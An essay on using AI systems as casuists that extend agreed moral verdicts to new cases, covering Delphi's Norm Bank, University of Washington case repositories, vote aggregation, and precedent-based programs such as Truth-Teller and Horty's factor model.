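# AI systems as casuists: extending agreed moral verdicts to new cases

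## Judging by cases, and why a long reflection might need it done at scale

Casuistry is the practice of deciding a moral case by comparing it with cases whose verdicts people already accept, without first deriving the answer from a moral theory. A verdict is a judgment on one case, such as "permitted", "wrong", or, for a case about an AI system's behavior, "this response is appropriate". Catholic moral theologians developed the method fully in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and common-law judges reason in a similar way from precedents. The word "casuistry" later became a pejorative term for clever excuse-making.

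In recent years researchers have tried to use machine learning for part of this work. The best-known attempt is Delphi, a model that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained on a large body of people's moral judgments. Other groups have begun to build repositories of judged cases to guide how AI systems behave. The approach is attractive because people who disagree about moral theory often agree about particular cases. A machine that extended their agreed verdicts to new cases might let them keep acting together while they still disagree about theory.

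### A pond, a famine and the distance between them

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer compared two children. One is drowning in a nearby pond, and a passer-by can save the child but will ruin a suit. Almost everyone agrees that the passer-by must help, which makes the pond a paradigm case, meaning a case with an agreed verdict that people compare other cases to. The other child is starving in a distant country, and the passer-by could buy the child food with money otherwise spent on luxuries. Many people think it acceptable to keep the money. Yet in both cases a child is in mortal need and help costs little, so a casuist looks for a difference between the cases, and the obvious candidate is distance.

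Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, uses Singer's pair to lay out the steps, following a model by Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar. Quick intuitions give the two verdicts. A person reasoning more slowly then notices that the cases are alike but the verdicts differ, and proposes distance as the difference between the cases. The next step is to test intuitively whether distance alone changes what a person owes. If it does not, the conflict between the verdicts begins to feel uncomfortable, and there are two ways to resolve it. One is to revise whichever verdict seems less secure, as Singer wanted his readers to do about the famine. The other is to look for a better difference. Perhaps the passer-by is the only person who can save the drowning child, whereas many people could feed the starving one. Singer answered this by imagining other adults around the pond, all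 doing nothing, and he thought the passer-by still may not walk on. Anyone who disagrees can propose a further difference, and the procedure starts again.

A factor is a feature that counts for or against a verdict, as distance would if it mattered. The procedure doesn't require anyone to say whether morality is fundamentally about consequences or duties. Paulo gives this as one reason ethicists like cases, which can bridge rival theoretical camps. Still, a person who concludes that distance does not matter has accepted a general claim that applies well beyond ponds and famines.

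A verdict can also depend heavily on which similarity people focus on. Paulo retells the story of Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter who collapsed at a family's door while fleeing the Nazis. The mother reluctantly decided to surrender him, since hiding him could get the whole family killed. Her son Marius asked what she would want another family to do if he were the fugitive, and she changed her mind. Paulo points out that this worked because the family saw Jan as a fellow Norwegian. If they had seen him as an outsider, the same reasoning might have led them to give him up.

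### Agreement without shared reasons

The standard evidence that casuistry can work among people of different creeds comes from a US government body of the 1970s. Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research to decide, among other things, under what conditions scientists could experiment on young children and prisoners. Five of its eleven members were scientists, and the rest were lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked on its staff, writes in *Equity and Principles* (1982) that one onlooker expected to see "matters of eternal principle decided by a six to five vote".

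The commissioners never split into scientists and non-scientists, and they came close to agreement on almost everything, down to the kind of consent that research on five-year-olds would require. Toulmin adds that this held as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it in detail with clearer and easier ones. The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, served as a paradigm case of wrongdoing. In a 2004 interview for an oral history published by HHS, the US health department, Toulmin said that nobody would defend the study and that it gave the commissioners a backstop to compare the harder questions against.

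The members disagreed afterwards, when they asked themselves why they agreed. The Catholics cited Catholic principles and the humanists cited humanist ones. Toulmin concluded that they were surer of their shared judgments than of the principles supposedly behind them. He came to suspect that people cite a principle mainly to square the group's conclusion with their other commitments. He later defended the method with Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (Jonsen and Toulmin 1988). They repeat the observation that the eleven commissioners largely agreed while they debated particular judgments, and attack what they call the "tyranny of principles".

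This account comes from two participants who became advocates, and the commissioners could also agree on principles, at least very broad ones. Jonsen recalls in *The Birth of the Belmont Report* that Congress had asked them to identify the ethical principles behind research on human subjects. Beauchamp, a philosopher who co-wrote a leading textbook of principle-based medical ethics, describes a Commission that struggled with principles from 1974 onwards. It ended with three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The commissioners had not worked out how to weigh these against each other, and Toulmin said in 2004 that they had been too easily satisfied with the formulation. They seem to have shared verdicts and principles but lacked a common account of how the principles produced the verdicts. They also reached those verdicts by talking face to face over several years, so their agreement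 is weak evidence of how people would answer a questionnaire separately.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named and defended this pattern. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls it an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a result and a narrow explanation for it but not on fundamental principle. For example, different people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they think humans owe something to nature, because species keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure plant may yield a medicine. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes people who disagree about an abstraction moving to something more particular, which reverses the usual philosophical advice. This approach also differs from the "overlapping consensus" of the political philosopher John Rawls, who was more interested in how people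 who disagree about particulars can agree on abstractions.

Sunstein means this largely as a description of how Anglo-American courts work, but he also approves of it. Judges have many cases and little time. They must live with colleagues and citizens whose deepest commitments they do not share, and they show respect by not attacking those commitments when they can decide a case without doing so. Sunstein grants that the approach has obvious disadvantages and that courts sometimes need high-level theory.

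Sunstein's judges nearly always give a reason for their votes, of low or middling generality, and go no further. A case library, a stored collection of cases and verdicts from which to decide new ones, therefore leaves out part of what the judges agreed to if it records only their verdicts. Sunstein also discusses the opposite arrangement, in which legislators agree that regulation must be "reasonable" and leave the details to others. People who were never party to the agreement then decide much of what "reasonable" requires. A finite list of verdicts similarly leaves new cases open, and whoever extends the list decides them.

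People also reach agreed verdicts in different ways. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, distinguishes consensus, in which people reach one conclusion from different premises, from compromise, in which each party still thinks another answer is right. His example of compromise is Britain's Warnock Committee, most of whose members recommended allowing research on human embryos for 14 days after fertilization and forbidding it afterwards. Neither people who give the embryo the full moral status of an adult nor people who care mainly about the medical benefits had their own reason to choose the fourteenth day. If a library records only "permitted on day 13, wrong on day 15", the verdict looks like the one on Tuskegee, and a reader or program trying to find the factor that explains it will search for one that doesn't exist.

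### Settling practice while theory stays open

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a long reflection, a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, thinks through its values before making irreversible decisions. The proposal is meant to avoid lock-in, where a value or decision becomes very hard to change. MacAskill has since argued for a related aim he calls viatopia. In an interview published by Wiblin (2026), he says that nobody knows enough about the best possible future to aim straight at it, and that fixing today's best guesses in place risks making their errors permanent. He would rather get society into a condition from which it can steer itself somewhere good, much as the US Constitutional Convention established a process of deliberation that left room for experiment.

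Like Sunstein's judges, people in a long reflection would have to decide cases before they agreed on a theory, possibly for generations. Doctors would still need to know whose refusal of treatment to respect, and engineers would still need to decide what a machine may do when its user asks for help with something cruel. If people agree on verdicts in such cases, they can act on them while they keep arguing about the reasons. They can also withdraw a bad verdict on one case far more easily than they can remove a bad theory from the institutions built on it.

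In the same interview, MacAskill objects to simply fixing obvious problems one at a time, because this risks missing existential threats. Casuistry also works one case at a time, so it may carry the same risk. It seems best suited to ordinary decisions. For rare and enormous ones, such as who should control a superintelligent machine, there may be no paradigm case close enough to help, and those are the decisions a long reflection is meant to postpone.

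### More cases than judges

Human panels are slow. Toulmin recalled in the HHS interview that research on fetuses was the central topic of the National Commission's first four months. At that pace, a panel would judge three classes of case a year. Benjamin reports that a hospital ethics committee spent two years on whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses may refuse lifesaving blood transfusions. It then gave up on a policy, described the competing principles and left the decision to patient and clinician. According to Wiblin, hundreds of millions of people already ask AI systems about therapy, politics and how to treat others. It is an extrapolation from examples like these that new cases would arrive faster than panels could judge them. Moral cases are also hard to count, since ten thousand similar requests might be one case or several hundred.

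Something similar happened in ancient Rome. According to Toulmin, who follows the legal historian Peter Stein, the priests of the College of Pontiffs settled disputes one by one for about three centuries. They did not have to cite a rule or even give a reason. Rome was small, its people had similar ideas of fairness, and they trusted the pontiffs. Then the caseload grew too large for the College. People had less trust in the junior judges who took the overflow, so their rulings had to follow explicit rules to be consistent. Law schools, an empire and its bureaucracy added to the pressure for rules.

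Rules let a system of judgment grow, but somebody has to write them, and people who have set aside their disagreement about theory would have to reopen much of it to choose the wording. An AI system seems to offer a way around this, since it could learn from the judged cases and decide new ones at any volume without a committee drafting general rules. It would have roughly the standing of the junior judges, who are fast and plentiful but not yet trusted. Some version of this may happen without anyone planning it. MacAskill expects people to hand more and more of their decisions to AI systems, and a handful of companies now set those systems' dispositions.

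The machine is a trained model, a computer program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers. Developers supply examples, here descriptions of cases paired with the verdicts people gave, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the numbers until the program's outputs match the examples more closely. A model generalizes when it also gives good outputs for inputs that were not among the examples. To check this, developers usually set some examples aside before training and measure the share the model gets right, called its held-out accuracy. Because these examples come from the same source as the training cases, a high score shows that the model has learned the pattern in that source. The same score is much weaker evidence that the model will judge new kinds of cases well, and a long reflection would keep producing those.

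Suppose a library holds only rescues close at hand, such as ponds, house fires and road accidents, all with the verdict "must help". The rules "prevent great harm whenever you can do so with little sacrifice" and "help the person in front of you" both fit every case. Both would also score perfectly on held-out rescues of the same sort, but they disagree about whether you must help in the distant famine. Many different rules fit the same finite set of verdicts, a problem called underdetermination. The famine is a contested case, meaning that moral theories that agree about the library give different verdicts on it. A model trained on the library will still give some answer about the famine unless its builders have arranged for abstention, where the model declines to give a verdict and returns the case to people.

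The model might extend the agreed verdicts only where Catholics, humanists and utilitarians, comparing the cases for themselves, would each have accepted the result, and hand the other cases back to people. People could then keep agreeing in practice as the number of cases grew, and argue about theory for as long as they needed. Alternatively, the way the model extends old verdicts to new cases might amount to one party's theory, or to a theory that no party holds. People who had agreed only to a list of verdicts would then be living by that theory, and they might be slow to notice because the model would match their verdicts on every case they had already judged.

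## How the libraries of judged cases are built

A theory can enter a case library before anyone trains a model on it, because the library's builders decide which cases to include, which features of each case to record, which answers the judges can choose from, and what to do when the judges disagree. Two teams have described their work in enough detail to trace these decisions. One built the Commonsense Norm Bank, the collection of about 1.7 million moral judgments used to train Delphi. The other, at the University of Washington, designed "case repositories", which are much smaller collections of questions that people might ask an AI system, with ratings of possible responses.

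### What went into the Norm Bank

Delphi's developers gathered many people's judgments of everyday situations and let a model find the patterns, because they did not want to choose a moral theory. *Can machines learn morality?* (2021) argues that society has reached no consensus on general moral principles, so scientists who wrote principles into a machine would be imposing their own. The idea goes back to a 1951 proposal by John Rawls, which he never tried. A philosopher would present moral situations to various people, look for what their judgments had in common, and state it as principles that would cover new situations.

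The developers built the Norm Bank by combining existing datasets, without collecting new judgments. By far the largest dataset comes from *Social Chemistry 101* (2020) by Maxwell Forbes and colleagues. It covers 104,000 situations from two Reddit forums, the Dear Abby advice column and a corpus of brief stories. One of the forums is "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Paid online workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb for the situations, nearly three for each. Each rule pairs an action with a judgment, such as "running the blender at 5am" with "it's rude".

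Delphi's developers split each rule into an action, which became the case, and a judgment, which became the verdict, with the original situation as optional background. Most entries therefore hold a worker's verdict on some kind of action that the letter brought to mind, not a verdict on the person who wrote to Dear Abby. This matters when norms conflict. Forbes and colleagues mention someone who wants to call the cops on the neighbors, where reporting a crime conflicts with being a friend. A casuist wants a case to include a decision about what the person should do, but a worker can write one rule for each norm without making that decision.

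The other main sources are three smaller datasets. For Moral Stories, writers received a rule from Social Chemistry and invented a situation with one action that follows the rule and one that breaks it. Delphi's developers labelled the first action good and the second bad, so these verdicts came from the rules. ETHICS contains short scenarios that workers labelled right or wrong. Its creators chose uncontroversial scenarios and left out topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. For the Social Bias Inference Corpus, workers marked social media posts as offensive or lewd. Delphi's developers rephrased each post as the act of saying or posting it, and labelled the act bad if the post was offensive or lewd, though nobody had asked the workers whether posting it was wrong. The developers added this dataset to reduce racism and sexism in the model, and they acknowledge that a general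 goal guided the choice.

| Source | Examples in the Norm Bank | Where the verdict comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1,449,134 | The judgment half of a worker's rule of thumb |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Whether the action follows the rule given to the writer |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 | Whether workers found a post offensive or lewd |
| ETHICS (commonsense part) | 20,948 | A worker's right-or-wrong label |

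A fifth dataset, Scruples, adds 28,296 comparisons between two actions, bringing the total to 1,670,620. However, the developers do not intend Delphi to be used for such comparisons.

Since Moral Stories also starts from Social Chemistry's rules, about 95 percent of the library goes back to that one dataset. Reddit posts and letters to an advice columnist thus largely determine which cases get in. The library has many quarrels between roommates but few contested cases. The developers' survey of topics found phrases like "military uniform at my wedding" and "roommate denied stealing the shoes". In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version of the preprint, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) concede that trade-offs of costs and benefits, such as mass genocide for the greater good, are under-represented.

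### Turning judgments into questions and answers

The developers used templates to put all this material into one format, a query and an answer. In one of the Moral Stories, a man named Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags. The templates produce a version with the action alone, another that adds that Mike has failed a big test and is frustrated, and a third that adds that he wants to release his frustration physically. Each version also appears as a question, making six entries, all with the verdict "it's fine".

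The figure of 1.7 million therefore counts versions of actions. If every action went through each template that applied to it, the table's figures work out to roughly 290,000 distinct judged actions. Another 478,000 entries are statements to agree or disagree with, which the developers also made from the rules of thumb. For example, they kept "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" and used a partly automatic procedure to produce "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no, it is kind". The second verdict follows only if a kind act cannot also be rude, which is a safe assumption here but would not be for every pair of words.

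Copying one verdict across all six versions of Mike's story assumes that the background makes no difference. That seems harmless for boxing. But suppose a character breaks a neighbor's window to rescue a child from a fire. A casuist would regard the fire as the detail that decides the case. If a version without the fire keeps the same verdict, the library will contain an entry in which breaking a neighbor's window is fine.

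The range of answers is also narrow. Social Chemistry sorts actions into good, bad and discretionary, where discretionary means the choice is up to the individual. The other three main sources offer only good and bad. None of them has a class for actions that people disagree about. The discretionary class does not serve this purpose, because labelling eating meat discretionary, for example, would mean agreeing with people who consider it a personal choice over those who consider it wrong.

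For most of the sources, the developers knew about the workers only from published descriptions. Jiang and colleagues sum them up as educated, white crowdworkers in the US. Delphi's 92.8 percent accuracy on held-out examples measures how well it matched that group's judgments. Unlike the members of the National Commission, these people worked separately and never had to defend an answer to someone who disagreed.

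### Objections to the Norm Bank

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, examined Delphi as an example of a line of research. They first object that a snippet of text stands in for a situation, with almost none of the surroundings a person would look at before judging. Snippets can also be ambiguous: "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" may describe the weapon or the victim. They cite an experiment in which people chose differently when they read a dilemma than when they had to act it out in virtual reality. Some of the verdicts are also not moral ones. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, "it's bad", is health advice, and its answer to drinking coffee as a Mormon, "you shouldn't", reflects a religious rule.

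Jiang and colleagues deliberately included both moral norms and social conventions, citing moral psychologists who find no coherent line between the two. That is a reasonable choice for a study of everyday judgment. It suits a case library less well, because a Catholic and a humanist may agree that loud talk in a library is rude but disagree about whether rudeness is a moral matter. Many entries do provide context by attaching a situation or an intention to the action, which helps, but they are still only one or two sentences long.

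Talat and colleagues call their objection to averaging the "tyranny of the mean." When a crowd guessed the weight of an ox, the average came very close. Averaging made sense there because anyone could check the ox's weight, but moral answers can't be checked by measurement. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudices against Roma, and a model trained on local opinion could reproduce them as moral verdicts. Talat and colleagues also argue that societies have changed their views on slavery and homosexuality through debate and dissent, which an average of existing opinion leaves out. This last point matters most for a long reflection, since an average taken at the start would record the views that people had meant to reconsider.

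The Delphi team accepts much of this. According to both accounts, a model trained on crowd judgments will pick up the crowd's prejudices, and Rawls later revised his method so that general principles could correct particular judgments as well as the reverse. Jiang and colleagues tried two corrections. They extended the library with 78,131 queries that the public had typed into a demonstration version of Delphi, most of them about race, gender and other social identities, and had at least three workers check each one. They also combined Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. They stress that using Gert's rules is not an endorsement and that other rules would fit as well. Somebody still has to pick the rules, though, which reopens the argument about theory.

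Jiang and colleagues cite work in comparative law, anthropology and psychology that finds large areas of shared morality, in response to the broader charge that machine morality is hopeless because people disagree so deeply. This work gives some support to the hope behind casuistry. But wide agreement across societies doesn't show that a US crowd's verdicts fall within it, and the same paper reports that Delphi gave the wrong verdict on eating with the left hand in India.

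Talat and colleagues also argue that Delphi's developers confuse description with prescription. Delphi outputs "it's rude" instead of reporting, as a poll could, that most workers called an act rude, and Talat and colleagues hold that giving a moral judgment is always prescribing. The distinction matters for diversity, because including conflicting opinions makes a survey more accurate but makes a system of ethics contradict itself. They add that nobody is accountable for the results, because the workers never saw the new cases to which a model extends their judgments.

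Delphi's developers reply that they built a descriptive model, that they released the Norm Bank without endorsing its contents, and that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on anyone's daily decisions. This is a fair defense of a research project, but it doesn't support using the Norm Bank to decide cases. Anyone who uses it that way treats the recorded verdicts as correct, or at least as binding for now, and so would have to endorse them even though the developers did not.

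### Case repositories for AI behavior

The University of Washington's method keeps more of the circumstances and asks for verdicts on an AI system's responses to users. Feng, Chen and colleagues developed it with a grant from OpenAI's program on democratic inputs to AI and described it in *Case Repositories* (2023). They meant it to complement "constitutional" methods, in which developers write general principles for a model to follow. They tested it on requests for legal advice.

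The team began by collecting 33 seed cases, some from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice and others from case studies and case law known to its practicing attorney. In one, the owner of a popular mobile game writes that the game is free but sells items to players, shows ads, and collects and sells user data, which the terms of service mention, and asks what the company's legal strategy should be. The question comes from the company rather than the players whose data it sells. A repository that started from a player's complaint would have collected verdicts on a different problem.

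In August 2023 the team held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, most of them lawyers in the US and UK. The experts looked at seed cases with five types of response:

- a warning that the question violates the content policy
- a refusal that advises seeing a professional
- a general answer without specific facts
- a detailed answer that cites particular laws
- a follow-up question to the user

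Experts were to call a response appropriate if they would have no concerns about a member of the public reading it. They then explained which features of the case, or "dimensions", had influenced them. For the mobile game, they named the states it operates in, whether the ad providers also collect data, whether minors play, what kind of data the company collects, and the wording of the terms of service.

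All five dimensions are ones a lawyer would choose, and they bear on the company's legal exposure. The list leaves out whether players understand that the company is selling their data, except where this affects the terms of service. None of the five responses includes telling the owner that the sale might be wrong even if it is legal, so no rating can favor that answer. The dimensions are also not yet factors in the casuist's sense. For example, cases can differ in "involvement of minors", but the dimension doesn't settle whether the presence of children is a reason to give a more detailed answer or to send the owner to a lawyer.

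The team then had GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, write new cases by varying a seed case along one dimension. For the ad providers' data collection, it wrote three versions, in which the providers collect no data, collect it but keep it to themselves, or collect it and share it with the company. Feng and colleagues consider this a well-constrained task because the model only alters details. But GPT-4 also changed the owner's question. In the seed case the owner asks an open question about legal strategy, while in all three new versions the owner asks specifically about data protection, advertising rules and user consent. If people rated a detailed answer as more appropriate for the new cases, the reason might be the ad providers' data practices or the better-informed question.

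In the last step, a worker from the general public reads a case with five responses and rates each response from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm the worker, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. Workers can also edit the generated cases to remove nonsense. Feng and colleagues warn that cases may make poor precedents if people have no firm view on them or if they lack key details. They were still looking for a way to tell when a case had enough ratings.

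A repository like this has an advantage over the Norm Bank because it stays outside the model. People can read, dispute or delete its entries, and different AI systems can use the same collection. Much of the method was still a proposal when the paper appeared. The University of Washington project's website has since invited experts in mental health and medicine to join further workshops. In August 2026, the site still listed two things as forthcoming: the results of the pilot study of public ratings, and methods for finding stored cases relevant to a new question and turning their ratings into a response. How well the public's ratings agree is therefore an open question for this method.

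### Three judges and a vote

The team expects disagreement and proposes to settle it democratically. According to its website, people can accept a decision they voted against if they regard the process as legitimate. This is a sensible way to govern a shared AI system, but it means the library can contain verdicts that some participants reject. The losing side accepts only that the vote was fair, whereas the parties to an incompletely theorized agreement all accept the verdict itself.

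A majority vote can create a rule that none of the judges proposed. Suppose three people judge whether a game company acts wrongly in selling its players' data. Anna thinks the sale is wrong only if the players include children, Ben only if the data reveals where players live, and Carla only if the terms of service hide the sale. If the builders of the library record the majority's verdict, they will mark a sale as wrong only when at least two of these conditions hold.

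| Features present | Anna | Ben | Carla | Recorded verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fine | fine | fine | fine |
| *a* only | wrong | fine | fine | fine |
| *a* and *b* | wrong | wrong | fine | wrong |
| *a*, *b* and *c* | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The other combinations work out the same way, so the recorded verdicts all fit the rule "wrong if at least two of the features are present". None of the three believes this rule, because each thinks that one particular feature decides the matter alone.

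Checking the library against each person's opinions would not reveal the problem. The three features can combine in eight ways, and the majority's rule matches each judge's verdicts on six of them, while any two judges agree on only four. The rule therefore looks like the best summary of everyone's views, although nobody holds it. It may even be a decent compromise, like the 14-day limit on embryo research, provided that people know it is one.

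Averaging the judges' ratings has a similar but graded effect. If each judge rates a sale 1 when their own feature is present and 5 when it is absent, the average falls from 5 to 3.7, 2.3 and 1 as the features add up. The result is a theory in which every feature adds the same amount of wrongness. Training a model on the three judges' separate answers without a vote doesn't help either, though the Norm Bank's developers took this approach when they used the workers' judgments unchanged. Talat and colleagues point out that such a model can at best reproduce the spread of answers that a poll would find. If it then outputs the most common answer, it still follows the majority.

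If the builders recorded each judge's reasons, the three views would stay separate, and the builders could see that the two-feature rule came from counting votes and that no judge holds it. They could also store only the cases on which all three judges agree, which are two of the eight, the sale with none of the features and the sale with all of them. Each of the other six could then go either way, so 64 different rules would fit the library, including Anna's, Ben's, Carla's and the two-feature rule.

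## Deciding new cases by explicit comparison with old ones

Using a stored collection of judged cases, such as the University of Washington's repository, to decide a new case requires a procedure for getting from the old verdicts to a new one. The oldest programs for this work roughly as a casuist does. They compare two cases feature by feature and show the result, so anyone who doubts a conclusion can look up the case behind it. A Catholic and a humanist can both check such a comparison without sharing a moral theory, but they must agree on which features to compare and what to do when no old case is close enough. The systems differ mostly on these two points.

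### Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, describe Truth-Teller, a program that compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. They drew on the revival of casuistry in medical ethics, including Jonsen and Toulmin's book and a procedure by the ethicist Carson Strong. In Strong's procedure, a person lists the principles and duties that bear on a case, the possible actions, and the factors on which cases of that type differ. For each action, the person then finds a paradigm case that would justify it, and asks which paradigm the case at hand most resembles. Truth-Teller performs only the comparison step of this procedure.

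Because the program does not read English, a person first encodes each case as a network that records who would tell the truth, who would hear it, who else it would affect, what the teller could do, and the reasons for each option. The scheme has about 80 kinds of relationship between people. It sorts every reason under fairness, veracity, producing benefit or avoiding harm, following the philosopher Sissela Bok's book on lying. In one case, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never done the kind of complex transaction the client needs. In another, Terry, a Little League coach, finds out halfway through the season that his star player is three months over the age limit.

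Truth-Teller starts by matching reasons. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the teams that play against Terry's have a right to a game played by the rules. The program pairs these because both fall under fairness. Terry's wish to set children an example of honesty has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a difference. It then labels the reasons, and fairness counts for more with Victor because a client trusts a lawyer more than rival teams trust a coach. Finally, it selects the points worth presenting and turns them into English. The finished text gives reasons why either man might have the stronger case for honesty, but no verdict. Victor has his client's trust. Terry has the children to think of, and his reasons for honesty are all principled and unselfish, whereas Victor might also be honest to win goodwill. When the program compared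 Victor with Josh, whom a murderer asks for the address of his next victim, it reported that the stakes were too different for a useful comparison.

Some of these labels reflect moral opinions. Truth-Teller treats a selfish motive as weakening Victor's case for honesty, but a utilitarian would say that his motive makes no difference to whether he should tell the client. The program ranks reasons more cautiously. One reason outranks another if it has graver consequences, or if it is stronger on at least one label, such as trust or duty, and weaker on none. Otherwise the program leaves the two unranked.

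Five ethicists graded the results from 1 to 10, as they would grade undergraduates' short answers. Twenty of the program's texts averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context. Two texts by people, a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor, averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8, though two of the program's texts scored higher than the weaker human one on all three scales. The test was small and fairly friendly to the program. Strong was one of the graders, and the people wrote about different pairs of cases than the program did. Several graders objected that Truth-Teller took the facts as fixed and never considered hypothetical changes to them. Casuists do this constantly, as Singer did when he put other adults around the pond.

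McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, describes a later program, SIROCCO, which takes a single new case and retrieves past cases and principles that may bear on it, leaving the verdict to people. He starts from the difficulty that nobody can define an ethical principle precisely enough to deduce verdicts from it. But experts link principles to particular facts whenever they explain a decision, so the record of those links can stand in for a definition. In McLaren's tests, SIROCCO predicted which principles and cases were relevant better than both a version without the information about links and a program that searched the full text of the cases.

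### When an old case settles a new one

The philosopher John Horty has given a formal account of when a precedent leaves a judge no choice in a new case. He describes each case as a set of factors, some favoring one side and some the other. In its simplest version, the account reduces to the a fortiori constraint, under which a new case must get the old verdict if it has every factor that favored the winning side and no factor for the losing side that the old case lacked. Truth-Teller's cautious rule for ranking two reasons works in much the same way, but Horty's constraint compares whole cases.

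Suppose a panel judges professionals in Victor's position. Its members agree on three factors for telling the client something and three for staying silent:

- p1: the client relies on the professional
- p2: a mistake would cost the client a great deal
- p3: the client has asked directly
- c1: telling would lose the professional the job
- c2: telling would break a promise of secrecy to someone else
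- c3: the client is frail and the news would be a shock

Each factor is either present or absent, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible cases. The panel's first case has p1 and p2 for telling and c1 against, and the verdict is "must tell". A new case falls under this precedent if it has p1 and p2 but neither c2 nor c3. Factors p3 and c1 can each be present or absent, so the precedent covers 2 × 2 = 4 cases, including itself.

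| For telling | For silence | What the precedent settles |
|---|---|---|
| p1, p2 | c1 | Must tell (the precedent) |
| p1, p2, p3 | c1 | Must tell |
| p1, p2 | none | Must tell |
| p1, p2, p3 | none | Must tell |
| p1, p3 | c1 | Open: a mistake would cost little |
| p1, p2 | c2 | Open: a promise is at stake instead of a job |
| p1, p2, p3 | c1, c2 | Open: stronger on both sides |

The other 57 cases are open too, so 60 of the 64 remain undecided. Two of the four settled cases have no factor for silence, so hardly anyone needed a precedent to decide them. Besides the original case, the decision settles only one in which the factors conflict.

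Horty's fuller account, the reason model, also uses the judge's reason. If the panel said that the client's reliance was enough by itself to outweigh the loss of the job, the decision covers all eight cases that have p1 and no factor for silence other than c1. But suppose half of the panel thought reliance was enough, and the other half thought the high cost of a mistake was enough. Each reason covers eight cases, but the two sets share only the four that the bare verdict settles. People in an incompletely theorized agreement can therefore accept the a fortiori cases together whatever their reasons, but this decision does not jointly commit them to any others.

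This guarantee holds for any theory on which each factor counts in the direction the panel gave it, provided the list of factors is complete. If the client in a new case is a child and nobody put age on the list, the constraint still requires the professional to tell. A judge would add the missing factor, but a program with a fixed list cannot. Choosing the list may already require some moral theory, which is a separate objection to the approach.

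### Distinguishing a precedent

In law, a judge distinguishes a precedent by deciding a similar case differently and pointing to a relevant difference. Suppose the panel's next case has p1 and p2 against c1 and c2, so that telling would also break a promise. The panel decides that the professional may stay silent. The first verdict stands, but it no longer gives any support for telling when both a job and a promise are at stake. The new decision also settles every case that has c1 and c2 and no factor for telling beyond p1 and p2. There are eight of these, and in each the professional may stay silent. The library now settles 12 cases in all and leaves 52 open.

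The panel could also have decided that the promise made no difference, which would have settled eight cases in favor of telling, including the original four. Both decisions are consistent with the precedent, so nothing in the library favors either one. The order in which cases arrive can therefore affect which verdicts the library eventually contains.

The account normally assumes that the library is consistent. Suppose a second panel had gone against c1 by allowing silence for a professional with all three factors for telling. The constraint would then require both verdicts in each panel's case. A large pooled collection such as the Norm Bank probably contains many conflicts of this kind. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, extends Horty's reason model to inconsistent libraries and argues that it still gives sensible results. *Rule based Classifier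 Models* (2025) builds on models that settle conflicts by the date of each decision and the rank of the court. A moral library has dates for its decisions but no higher court.

Canavotto and Horty's *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* is about how precedent can also constrain the steps on the way to a verdict. To decide whether a client "relies on" a professional, for example, the panel must look at plainer facts, such as whether the client pays for advice and has anyone else to ask. A past ruling that certain facts amounted to reliance can constrain later rulings on reliance, even in cases with different verdicts. This settles more cases, but only if reliance carries the same weight whatever facts establish it. A client who could easily get a second opinion may still rely on a lawyer, but less heavily than one who has nobody else to ask.

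This approach is attractive for machine ethics because nobody has to write down all the norms in advance. Each decision adds a little to the norms, and people can see exactly which ones the system contains. Horty co-leads a project with this aim. According to WWTF, a Viennese science fund, the project's leaders want to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can apply and explain. They also want to derive complex norms from simple decisions, much as lawyers argue from cases.

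### Case Law Grounding

Encoding factors by hand would be far too slow for the number of questions that people put to AI systems. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, propose a procedure that works directly on the text of cases and that either a person or a language model can carry out. It has three steps:

1. Retrieval. A model converts each case into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program fetches the stored cases that are closest to the new one, 15 of them in the main experiment.
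2. Selection. The person or language model marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as one that does not apply, without having to say why.
3. Decision. The program counts the verdicts of the marked cases and gives the new case the most common one.

Two texts can be similar in wording without describing morally similar cases. Chen and Zhang point out that they may share only a name or a place. Singer's pond case would probably be rated closer to a story about a swimming lesson than to one about a famine, although the pond is famous for its comparison with famine. The program cannot use a relevant case as a precedent unless it retrieves it.

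Of the paper's two versions, which report different experiments, only the 2023 one tests moral verdicts. There, 156 paid online workers judged either Reddit comments or posts from the forum "Am I the Asshole?". For the posts, they had to predict whether the forum had found the author at fault. Some worked from the forum's guidelines and others from retrieved posts and their verdicts. The 48 posts were chosen to be hard, and copying the nearest stored cases did no better on them than a coin toss. Workers with guidelines matched the forum 49.6 percent of the time, and workers with old cases 59.2 percent. The gap fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

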